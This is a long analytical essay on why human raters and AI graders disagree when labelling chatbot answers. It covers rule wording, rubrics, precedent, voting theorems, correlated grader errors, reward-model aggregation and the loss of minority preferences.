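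When the principles did agree, 28.9% of the human labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data contradicted them. In the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.0% for labels about safety, 14.4% for general preference and 20.0% for helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call the labels that contradicted the principles arbitrary.

The word "arbitrary" is too strong. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, so they can't have disobeyed them. There can be a "consensus" when one principle favors a response and the other twenty favor neither. And GPT-4o decided what every principle required, so a label counts as arbitrary whenever the rater and GPT-4o read a principle differently. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and it shows in their results. GPT-4o's own choices contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time. On Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted it 9.3% of the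 time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%, even though models could decline to choose when a pair was close, and those pairs weren't counted.

The 28.9% may also reflect ordinary rater noise. If two raters each independently contradict the consensus 28.9% of the time, they agree with each other on 59% of pairs (0.711² + 0.289²). Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and crowdworkers. The study therefore shows that these labels follow the principles loosely, but not whether raters who had read the principles would have agreed more.

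Buyl and colleagues also examined which principle raters favored when two conflicted. They gave each principle a weight and applied the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of answers. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, no principle was favored every time. Raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech.

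The researchers compared raters with models by measuring the share of pairs of principles that the two ranked in opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. Reward models that the researchers trained on the raters' choices differed from the raters on 14 to 21%. Among models the researchers didn't train, GPT-4o differed from the raters on 35% of pairs for Anthropic's data and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. On the other dataset, DeepSeek-V3 differed on only 16%. A list of principles leaves each rater or AI grader to decide how to rank them, so a developer who wants raters and graders to use the same order has to write it down.

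### Fifty-six rules and five models

AI graders can disagree even when they apply a single principle. In a study by He and colleagues, five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. The models could answer only yes or no.

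The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the models say yes, then

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. For a 3–2 split, $p$ is 0.6, so $H$ is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or 0.971. For a 4–1 split, $H$ is 0.722. With five models, these two values and 0 are the only ones possible for a single reply. A rule's score is the average over all the replies.

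For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most on a rule that a reply must clearly recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They were unanimous on only 6% of conversations, and the average entropy was 0.81, which implies that they split 3–2 on about 53% of conversations and 4–1 on about 41%. In a 3–2 split, six of the ten possible pairs of models disagree, and in a 4–1 split, four do. Two models picked at random would therefore disagree on about 48% of conversations, close to the 50% expected if each model had labelled by coin flip.

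The high entropy could come from level noise, meaning consistent differences in strictness between models, rather than from guessing. It would be just as high if three lenient models nearly always said yes and two strict ones nearly always said no. He and colleagues found that models differ in how they read rules by default. All five favoured a broad reading that serves the rule's purpose over a narrow one that follows its words, but some did so more strongly than others, and the preference varied from rule to rule.

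The set-up probably made the disagreement worse, too. Anthropic's original rules favour whichever of two replies does *more* to support equality, but He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements. If a reply fixes a spreadsheet formula, a literal reader would say it doesn't "clearly recognize" a right to equality, while another would say it does because nothing in it offends against equality. The models could not answer that the rule doesn't apply. In constitutional AI, a grader compares two replies, and the rule would favour neither of two spreadsheet formulas. The grader would still have to choose one, so an irrelevant rule can add noise to the training data in that system as well.

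### Telling graders how to read a rule

Courts have long had methods for reading unclear statutes, and He and colleagues turned twelve of them into instructions for the models. Under "narrow", a model applies the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores any wider purpose. Under "broad", it serves the purpose even if that means departing from the words. "Negative implication" means treating whatever a rule doesn't mention as deliberately left out. "Harmonization" means reading the parts of a rule so that they don't contradict one another, and "surplus meaning" means assuming that every word adds to the meaning.

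The researchers tried each method on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations:

| The reply must … | No method | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 |
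| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad, harmonization) | 0.55 |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 |

The best method lowered entropy by a quarter to a third. No method was best for all five rules, and a poor choice could leave disagreement unchanged or slightly increase it. Negative implication was the best method for two of the rules but made no difference for the one about caution. A developer would have to test the methods on each rule and keep the best one. Picking the best of twelve after seeing the results makes the gain look a little larger than it is.

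Some of the improvement may also come from something other than legal method. One instruction, "consistent usage", is to give a term the same meaning each time it appears in a rule. The rule about assumptions is a single sentence that repeats no important term, so the instruction doesn't apply to it, but entropy still fell from 0.59 to 0.48. The prompts with a method also included a warning that rules can be ambiguous and an instruction to resolve the ambiguity. The plain prompt had neither, and this difference may explain part of the improvement. A fairer baseline would include both without naming any method.

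### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy from He and colleagues resembles what a government agency does when it turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. They used one model, Qwen2.5-32B, as the judge and had it apply each of the twelve methods in turn, which produced twelve readings of each rule. A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one version, it proposed ten rewrites per round, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement among the twelve readings. In the other, they trained the smaller model with a reward weighted 80% toward agreement and 20% toward staying close to the original text.

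The results on new conversations were dramatic. These are the best rewrites that most human reviewers accepted as faithful to the original:

| Original rule, shortened | Rewritten rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Don't infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
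| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Don't violate freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Discourage and oppose torture | Don't promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |

When one of twelve readings differs from the rest, the entropy is about 0.414. The original rule about threats to humanity therefore scored as if one reading had differed on every conversation. After the rewrite, it scored as if one had differed on about 8% of them.

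Three of the five rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition. The original rule about torture requires the chatbot to oppose it, and the new one only forbids supporting it. (One passage in the paper describes this change in reverse, but the list of rules has it in this order.) A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so graders who read the original rule literally can disagree with those who read it generously about whether the recipe passes. Graders agree under the new rule because nearly every ordinary conversation, including the recipe, plainly doesn't support torture and so passes.

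That may be what Anthropic's staff would have wanted for soup recipes. But if a user writes approvingly about torturing prisoners and the chatbot politely changes the subject, the reply satisfies the rewritten rule but breaks the original. Seven reviewers scored the rewrite 1 if it kept the original meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. Their average score was 0.43, so not all of them thought it kept the meaning.

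The experiment without a reward for staying close to the text strayed much further from it. It turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every reply include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". The average score was −0.86, so nearly all the reviewers must have seen a significant change. Such a rule could still produce agreement, because hardly any reply contains a song and a violation can be found under every reading of the rule. Entropy is 0 whenever everyone gives the same answer, whether yes or no, and unlike kappa it doesn't correct for agreement that arises because one answer is almost universal.

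How consistently one model applies a rule under different readings can differ from how well five models agree on it. The rule about equality divided the five models more than any other, yet Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on it hardly changed under different reading methods and were the most stable for any of the 56 rules. The rules about torture and freedom of thought were among the five that the different readings divided most, but the five models were unanimous on more than three-quarters of the conversations. He and colleagues used the twelve readings to choose which rules to rewrite, so they rewrote rules on which different models already mostly agreed. Their results show that new wording can make one model less sensitive to instructions, but a developer who wants several graders to agree would need to test the wording on several graders.

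### Narrow rules and rubrics

Narrow prohibitions were generally the most stable rules in the same experiment. The twelve readings rarely differed on whether a reply was threatening, hateful or a piece of specific medical advice. They differed most on existential risk, long-term risk, and putting obedience ahead of selfishness. A grader has to guess at a reply's effects on humanity because, unlike a threat, they can't be found in the text.

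Rubrics go further by replacing one broad question with many small ones. Shaik and colleagues' AI graders generally agreed more often on these than people do when they choose the better of two answers, though many of the questions may have been easy. But written criteria don't guarantee agreement, even among experts. The HealthBench physicians had them and still disagreed, most often when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, and more detailed criteria wouldn't supply missing facts about the patient.

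A rubric also moves discretion to the person who writes it, much as the sentencing guidelines moved it to prosecutors. Suppose a rubric for the tired user awards five points for explaining the likely causes and three for urging a visit to the doctor. The answer that explains wins 5–3. If the points were swapped, the other answer would win. Careful graders would agree perfectly in both cases, but the original disagreement about what a chatbot should do would remain between the people who might write the rubric. To measure it, several people would have to write rubrics for the same prompt independently, and someone would then count how often those rubrics produce different winners.

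### Earlier decisions instead of rules

Many courts follow precedent as well as statutes. Each time a court settles a new question, the range of acceptable readings narrows. A few researchers have tried something similar with AI, as He and colleagues note. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang's *Case Law Grounding*, for example, proposes using past decisions to guide both human and AI judgments.

In labelling, this would mean keeping a file of decided cases. For each new pair of answers, the rater or AI grader would see a few similar pairs and their verdicts, preferably with reasons. The shared channels in which OpenAI and Anthropic answered raters' questions were an informal version of this. The method suits judgments that people can make but can't easily put into words. For example, showing ten refusals that lecture and ten that are merely firm is much easier than writing a rule to separate them.

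However, precedent has the same weakness as rules, because somebody has to decide whether the new case resembles the old one. One rater may compare the tired user to an earlier user with a headache, for whom the explanation was preferred, while another may think of a user with chest pain, for whom the referral was preferred. In legal experiments, precedent made little difference to the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study or to the language models in Katz and Zamir's. Neither study tested a large file of close matches, which a labelling team could build.

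Following precedent also makes the first decision matter more. Suppose 60% of raters would choose the explanation for the tired user and 40% the referral. Two raters who judge separately agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the first rater's choice binds everyone who gets a similar case, they always agree, but there is a 40% chance that they all follow the choice most of them would have rejected. Letting eleven raters vote on the first case would reduce that chance to about 25%. Higher courts can overrule a bad precedent, and a labelling team that followed past decisions would need some way to overrule bad ones too.

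## When does combining several judgments remove disagreement?

Voting works best when a question has one right answer and the voters make mistakes independently. Suppose raters judge whether an AI answer contains a factual error, and each is right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three raters are right (0.7³, or 34%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44%), which adds up to 78%. A majority of five is right 84% of the time.

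The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It requires two options, voters who are each right more than half the time, and independent errors. Under those conditions, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is instead right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If three raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel of such raters would almost always be wrong.

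Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It means that when one rater gets an item wrong, another is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Raters can break this condition by conferring, or by falling for the same trick even if they have never met. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022) apply jury theorems to academic reviewing and also have to consider how independence might fail among reviewers.

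### Mistakes that raters share

Suppose a fifth of the items are misleading, perhaps because a fluent answer contains an error that few people notice. Raters are right 10% of the time on these items and 85% of the time on the rest, so their overall accuracy is still 70%.

| Raters voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, a fifth of items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
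| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

A large panel is nearly always right on the ordinary items and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones, so adding raters can't raise its accuracy above 80%.

Averages of scores or prison sentences have a similar limit. Let each judgment have variance $s^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the sum of $n$ judgments is $ns^2$ from the judges separately plus $n(n-1)rs^2$ from the pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their average:

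$$s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

If judges' errors are independent, averaging five judgments leaves a fifth of the original variance. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.3$, it leaves 44%, and adding more judges cannot reduce that below 30%. In general, averaging $n$ correlated judges reduces variance as much as averaging $n/[1+(n-1)r]$ independent ones. At $r = 0.3$, five judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent judges, and a thousand are equivalent to 3.3.

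Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every judge shares, and this formula, which measures only scatter, doesn't capture it. Voting can amplify such a bias. If each rater independently prefers the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a majority vote of eleven raters favors it 75% of the time and a majority vote of 101 favors it 98% of the time, so repeating the 101-rater vote would almost always give the same result.

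### Judges who consult one another

Before the federal sentencing guidelines, judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn used sentencing councils to try to reduce disagreement. In Brooklyn, for example, the judge responsible for a case consulted two colleagues about the sentence and then made the final decision alone. According to Ho, a legal scholar at Stanford, the Detroit judge Theodore Levin reported that his court's council affected the sentence in a third of cases.

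Diamond and Zeisel's *Sentencing Councils* (1975) measured how much councils in Chicago and Brooklyn reduced sentencing disparity by having several judges consider the same defendants. Each council removed only about 10% of the disparity in the cases it heard. One proposed remedy was to require the sentencing judge to adopt the median of the recommended sentences. If three randomly chosen judges recommend sentences separately, and the recommendations follow a bell curve, the median has a standard deviation about a third smaller than a single judge's sentence. Requiring the median would therefore probably have reduced disparity much more than discussion did.

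Consultation doesn't seem to have given the judges a common approach to later cases either. The ten Brooklyn judges in the 1974 Second Circuit experiment all had at least two years' experience with the council, but they sentenced alone for the experiment. Five gave the bank robber fifteen years, two gave him ten, and the others gave him eight, six and five. Partridge and Eldridge therefore doubted that councils create a shared view of sentencing. Their experiment couldn't test how a council affects sentences in the cases it discusses, and they presumed that Brooklyn's real sentences were closer together.

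The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981), a before-and-after study, is even less encouraging. It covers about 8,500 cases from the late 1950s and the 1960s, including some from Philadelphia, which had no council. The researchers divided the cases from the other three courts into thirty categories by court, crime and type of sentencing decision. After the councils began, disparity fell in seven categories, rose in eight and stayed the same in fifteen. In Chicago it fell in four of nine categories and rose in one, while in Brooklyn it rose in six of twelve and fell in none.

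The researchers suggest that the results differed because the councils worked differently. Chicago's judges wanted consensus and could hear from all their colleagues. In Brooklyn, three judges hurried through many cases while others waited their turn, and they showed little concern when they disagreed. Such meetings may have shown judges where they differed without giving them any reason to resolve their differences. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing surprising results from only three courts.

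The two results for Brooklyn don't necessarily conflict. Diamond and Zeisel measured how much the final sentences converged in the cases the council heard. The Federal Judicial Center compared whole periods, during which the judges and the cases could also have changed. I trust Diamond and Zeisel's design more for measuring the immediate effect of a discussion, because it compares judges on identical cases.

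### Panels that vote

An appeal court goes further than a sentencing council, because the majority of the panel decides the case. How much this reduces disagreement depends on how the court's judges would split. Suppose a share $q$ of them would reverse a lower court's ruling, and each panel has three judges drawn at random who vote without influencing one another. A panel then reverses with probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$.

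| Judges who would reverse | Two single judges disagree | Two panels of three disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 30% | 42% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Panels remove most of the disagreement caused by a few unusual judges, but they remove no disagreement when the court is evenly divided. That fits Copus and Hübert's finding that many Ninth Circuit cases could come out differently with a different panel. Real panels deliberate, so their members' votes aren't independent.

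### Discussion that worked

Food inspectors near Seattle benefited more from consulting one another than Brooklyn's judges did. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, ran a randomised trial with the health department of King County, Washington, that assigned half the department's inspectors to peer review. For sixteen weeks, each of them spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two recorded violations separately, then discussed any differences. They disagreed about 60% of the time. The department used these disagreements at weekly meetings to decide which parts of the health code needed better guidance and training.

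Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17 to 19% more violations. The increase came mainly from inspectors who had previously recorded few, so differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. Although recording more violations doesn't necessarily mean being right more often, some of the increase probably reflects better inspection. For example, one experienced inspector taught colleagues to ask for meat slicers to be taken apart, because a slicer can look spotless and still be dirty inside.

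That sort of knowledge is easy to pass on because the other inspector can look inside the slicer and see the dirt. A judge who thinks robbers deserve long sentences has nothing comparable to show a colleague who doesn't. The department also followed up the disagreements with training, which may have mattered as much as the conversations.

Discussion can also spread a mistake. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and judge separately, their majority is right 78% of the time and they are unanimous 37% of the time. Suppose instead that the first rater speaks, and each of the others has a 50% chance of adopting that answer rather than judging alone. The majority is then right only 72% of the time, but the three are unanimous 63% of the time, so a developer who measured only agreement would think the discussion had helped.

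Recording each person's judgment before anyone speaks, as the inspectors did, avoids most of this problem. The developer can combine the separate judgments and still use the discussion to find out why people differed. If raters change their judgments afterwards, it makes sense to keep both the original and the revised ones.

### Panels of AI graders

A panel of AI graders looks attractive because the graders can judge separately without special arrangements. Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that a panel of smaller, varied models did better than a single large model on six datasets. Shaik and colleagues' benchmark for office files builds on that work by taking the majority verdict of three graders.

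Messing also found that combining graders helped on the comparisons from Chatbot Arena. When scoring each answer from 1 to 5, one grader with one wording of the instructions agreed with the human voter 67.0% of the time. Averaging the scores of three graders over five wordings raised this to 72.5%. When the graders instead chose directly between the two answers, the gain was only 1.3 points.

However, separate graders can still make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine graders from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the graders decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

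The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, nine graders were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Five graders were equivalent to 2.0, so the last four added little. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, while its members averaged 67.5%. A developer who didn't know which grader was best would therefore have gained 4.5 points on average by using all nine instead of one. But the best grader scored 71.8%, almost as much as the panel. On three other datasets, including one of preference pairs, the best grader beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The best grader wasn't the same model on every dataset, so a developer would need some labelled examples to identify it.

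Using models from different companies helped only slightly. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the graders to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried weighting the more accurate graders' votes and estimating each grader's typical errors. Of the methods that worked reliably, none closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved.

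Human disagreement about the right label can't be the main explanation for these shared errors. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, and on preference pairs with fixed answers they were equivalent to 2.0. Some of the shared errors may not be errors, though, because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. If 51 of 100 people choose one label, a panel that chooses the other has hardly made a mistake.

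By the same method, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favors people because the human majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On some benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Errors were more correlated among models with the same developer or base architecture, and also among more accurate models. Kohli's graders are no longer the newest, but replacing them with better models wouldn't necessarily make the panel's errors more independent.

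Adding a different kind of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models from two vendors and finds that their errors are correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's high-confidence errors, so passing cases from one kind of grader to the other gained little. Both kinds may make the same errors because they read rubrics too literally or because they avoid giving top marks, but the data couldn't show which.

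Adding one human rater to Kohli's panel would raise it from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 3.2, if the human's errors were independent of the AI graders' and equally large, and if the developer weighted the votes properly. Adding nine more AI graders of the same kind would raise it only to 2.4. Humans and AI graders both favour long answers, so their errors aren't fully independent and the real gain from a human would be smaller. Even so, a modest number of human labels may help more than a much larger panel of AI graders.

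### More graders, more repeats or more items?

To judge a single answer, it is usually better to ask a second grader than to ask the first one again, provided the two cost about the same and are about equally accurate. Suppose the variation between repeated calls adds a variance of 40 to a score, and the errors a grader repeats on every call add 20. Averaging three calls to one grader leaves a variance of 40/3 + 20, or about 33. Averaging one call to each of three graders leaves 60/3, or 20, if their repeated errors are independent. If the graders share some of these errors, the variance is between 20 and 33.

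For a benchmark's average score, the number of items also matters. Messing estimated the uncertainty of the AILuminate safety score under different designs. Going from one grader and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with three graders, five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and cut the error by only about another 5%. Using fewer items and more graders cut the error by up to 9% at no extra cost.

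When there is no AI grader, it is better to spend a budget on more items. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, Messing found that asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget first on more questions and then on varied wordings.

The chatbot being tested also adds noise. On the office-file benchmark, scores varied more between new sets of answers than between regradings of the same answers, so Shaik and colleagues recommend spending money on new answers before more regrading.

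Collecting more judgments does not remove a bias that all the graders share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a chatbot answers half its questions correctly, this grader will pass 60% of the answers (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). Grading a million more questions would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the correct 50%.

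The remedy is to have people label some of the same answers and use their labels to estimate the grader's two error rates. Let $\hat p$ be the share of answers the grader passes, $q_1$ the share of right answers it accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers it rejects. The corrected score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here that gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%, which is correct. In practice, the error rates are estimates. With 200 human labels, half on right answers and half on wrong ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected score a margin of error of about 9 points, no matter how many answers the grader marks. Reporting the share of 200 random answers that people accepted would give a margin of about 7 points, so this grader isn't worth using. If a grader misjudged only 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the margin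 would fall to about 3 points.

The correction treats the human verdict as the truth, so it can't remove a bias the human raters share. It also requires a single human verdict on each answer, even when no answer is right for everyone.

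## When does combining judgments hide a disagreement about values?

Suppose 60% of people want the chatbot to explain what might be causing the user's tiredness, and 40% want it to send the user to a doctor. They have all read both answers carefully and differ only in how they weigh the aims. A rater picked at random favours the explanation 60% of the time. The majority of a random panel of five favours it 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 favours it about 98% of the time.

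The percentages would be the same if the question were factual and each rater were right 60% of the time, but then the majority of a large panel would nearly always be right. When raters disagree about values, the majority shows only which group is larger. A developer who keeps just the majority labels can't tell the two situations apart. Larger panels make the labels more consistent, but 40% of people still want the other answer.

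### The voting rule inside a reward model

Many developers fit one reward model to all raters' choices instead of holding a vote on each pair. This also combines the choices, but by a rule that nobody picked. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when choices depend on "hidden context", fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to them ranks the answers by a voting method called Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater had. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

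The reason is that at the best possible fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $r(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins must get the highest score.

Take three answers to the tired user. A explains the causes in full, B explains them briefly and recommends a doctor, and C only recommends a doctor. Sixty percent of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

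| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest sum, so it gets the highest score and training pushes the chatbot towards it. But 60% of people prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. The fitted scores imply that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. This happens because each answer can have only one score, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

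B may still be a sensible compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But A would have won if raters had never seen C, which nobody ranks first, and that is harder to defend. The outcome also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. If raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score, even with everyone's ranking unchanged.

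Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 shows that every method of combining rankings violates at least one of four reasonable requirements. One is that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third, like C. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites the theorem to argue that no way of combining different preferences is neutral, but acknowledges that Arrow's conditions don't carry over exactly because reward models produce numerical scores rather than rankings.

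For the Borda result, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In practice, raters compare only a few answers to each prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce an unlimited number of answers, and it changes while the developer is still collecting data. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely in a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, but for a real chatbot the theorem describes a tendency, not exact scores.

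Borda voting also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the sums would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. A hired rater who sees two answers at a time would struggle to plan this, but an organised group that floods a public feedback button would find it easier.

### When a minority has more at stake

Random errors cause little trouble for this kind of training. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds the same sort of random error to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit to people, as intended. The ranking can go wrong when some people care much more than others.

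Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit from the extra text and 20% gain twenty, the average user gains 3.2 points. But the feedback records only which answer people prefer, not how much they gain or lose. Because 80% of it goes against mentioning the grant, training removes the mention.

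Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to strong preferences could lead a chatbot to cater to whoever holds the most extreme views. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much a population can lose. They suppose that each person values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\beta = 5$, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but if the values differ by only 0.1, the figure falls to 62%. The distortion of a training method is then

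$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average value any chatbot could achieve}}{\text{average value the method achieves}}$$

in the worst population imaginable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. In other words, even the best method may deliver only about 40% of the value that was available.

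A population based on their proof shows why. Twenty percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The 20% nearly always choose the special answer, while the 80% have only a weak preference against it and choose it 38% of the time. Overall, it wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer. Its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08, but the win rates don't show this difference. If each person made several comparisons, a method that recorded who chose what could detect that the same people keep choosing the same answer, but standard methods don't check for this.

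If the chatbot can change freely, standard reward-model training has a worst-case distortion between 2.5 and 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. Under the usual limit on how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point, the worst case can grow exponentially with $\beta$. The chatbot may then have to choose between two answers whose scores come mostly from comparisons with a third answer that it can hardly use. This exponential result relies on raters comparing answers very different from those the starting model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion gets when raters compare the answers that the starting model tends to produce.

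An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. It achieves the best possible guarantee, about 2.5, with or without a limit on how far training can move the chatbot. Without that limit, it corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

Nash learning wouldn't necessarily help a minority. In the three-answer example, it would give everyone A because A beats both other answers, so 40% of people would always get the answer they rank last. Its guarantee is only about how the average person fares in the worst case. These figures don't estimate how much value today's chatbots lose.

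The same mathematics applies to public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so Gölz and colleagues warn that its top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often. Changing how often each pair appears can change the winner, as the three-answer example showed.

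### Whose preferences disappear?

The worry is that the same people keep losing. If different people lost each vote, everyone would get their way much of the time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that a user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style all at once. If people split 60–40 on each of these, and the three preferences are unrelated, a chatbot that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22% of people.

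Several papers link these losses to demographic groups. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, says majority voting is one of the main places where demographic discrimination occurs. It also argues that treating high agreement as a sign of quality gives developers a reason to remove dissenting raters. The paper on personalised preferences cites work by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which models predicted minority raters' views badly even when they predicted the majority's well.

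Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find out what dissenting raters care about without asking them. They listed 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and had an AI model mark which ones appear in each text. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels to find which concepts led that rater to call a text unsafe. For AI graders, these models predicted the verdict more than 80% of the time. Demographic groups among the human raters in the DICES safety dataset had systematically different priorities, which a majority vote would have hidden.

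The method is attractive because people often can't explain their own decisions accurately. But it can only find patterns that the 483 concepts capture. A rater who consistently misread the instructions would also show a stable pattern, so someone still has to work out whether a pattern reflects a value.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that AI graders do not consistently favour the groups that write most of the internet. In one dataset the models agreed less often with raters who were white, male or college-educated, and in other datasets the pattern was different. Replacing human raters with a grader may still leave some groups' views less well represented, but a developer can't assume in advance which groups those will be and has to check each dataset.

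### Can an AI grader tell when people would disagree?

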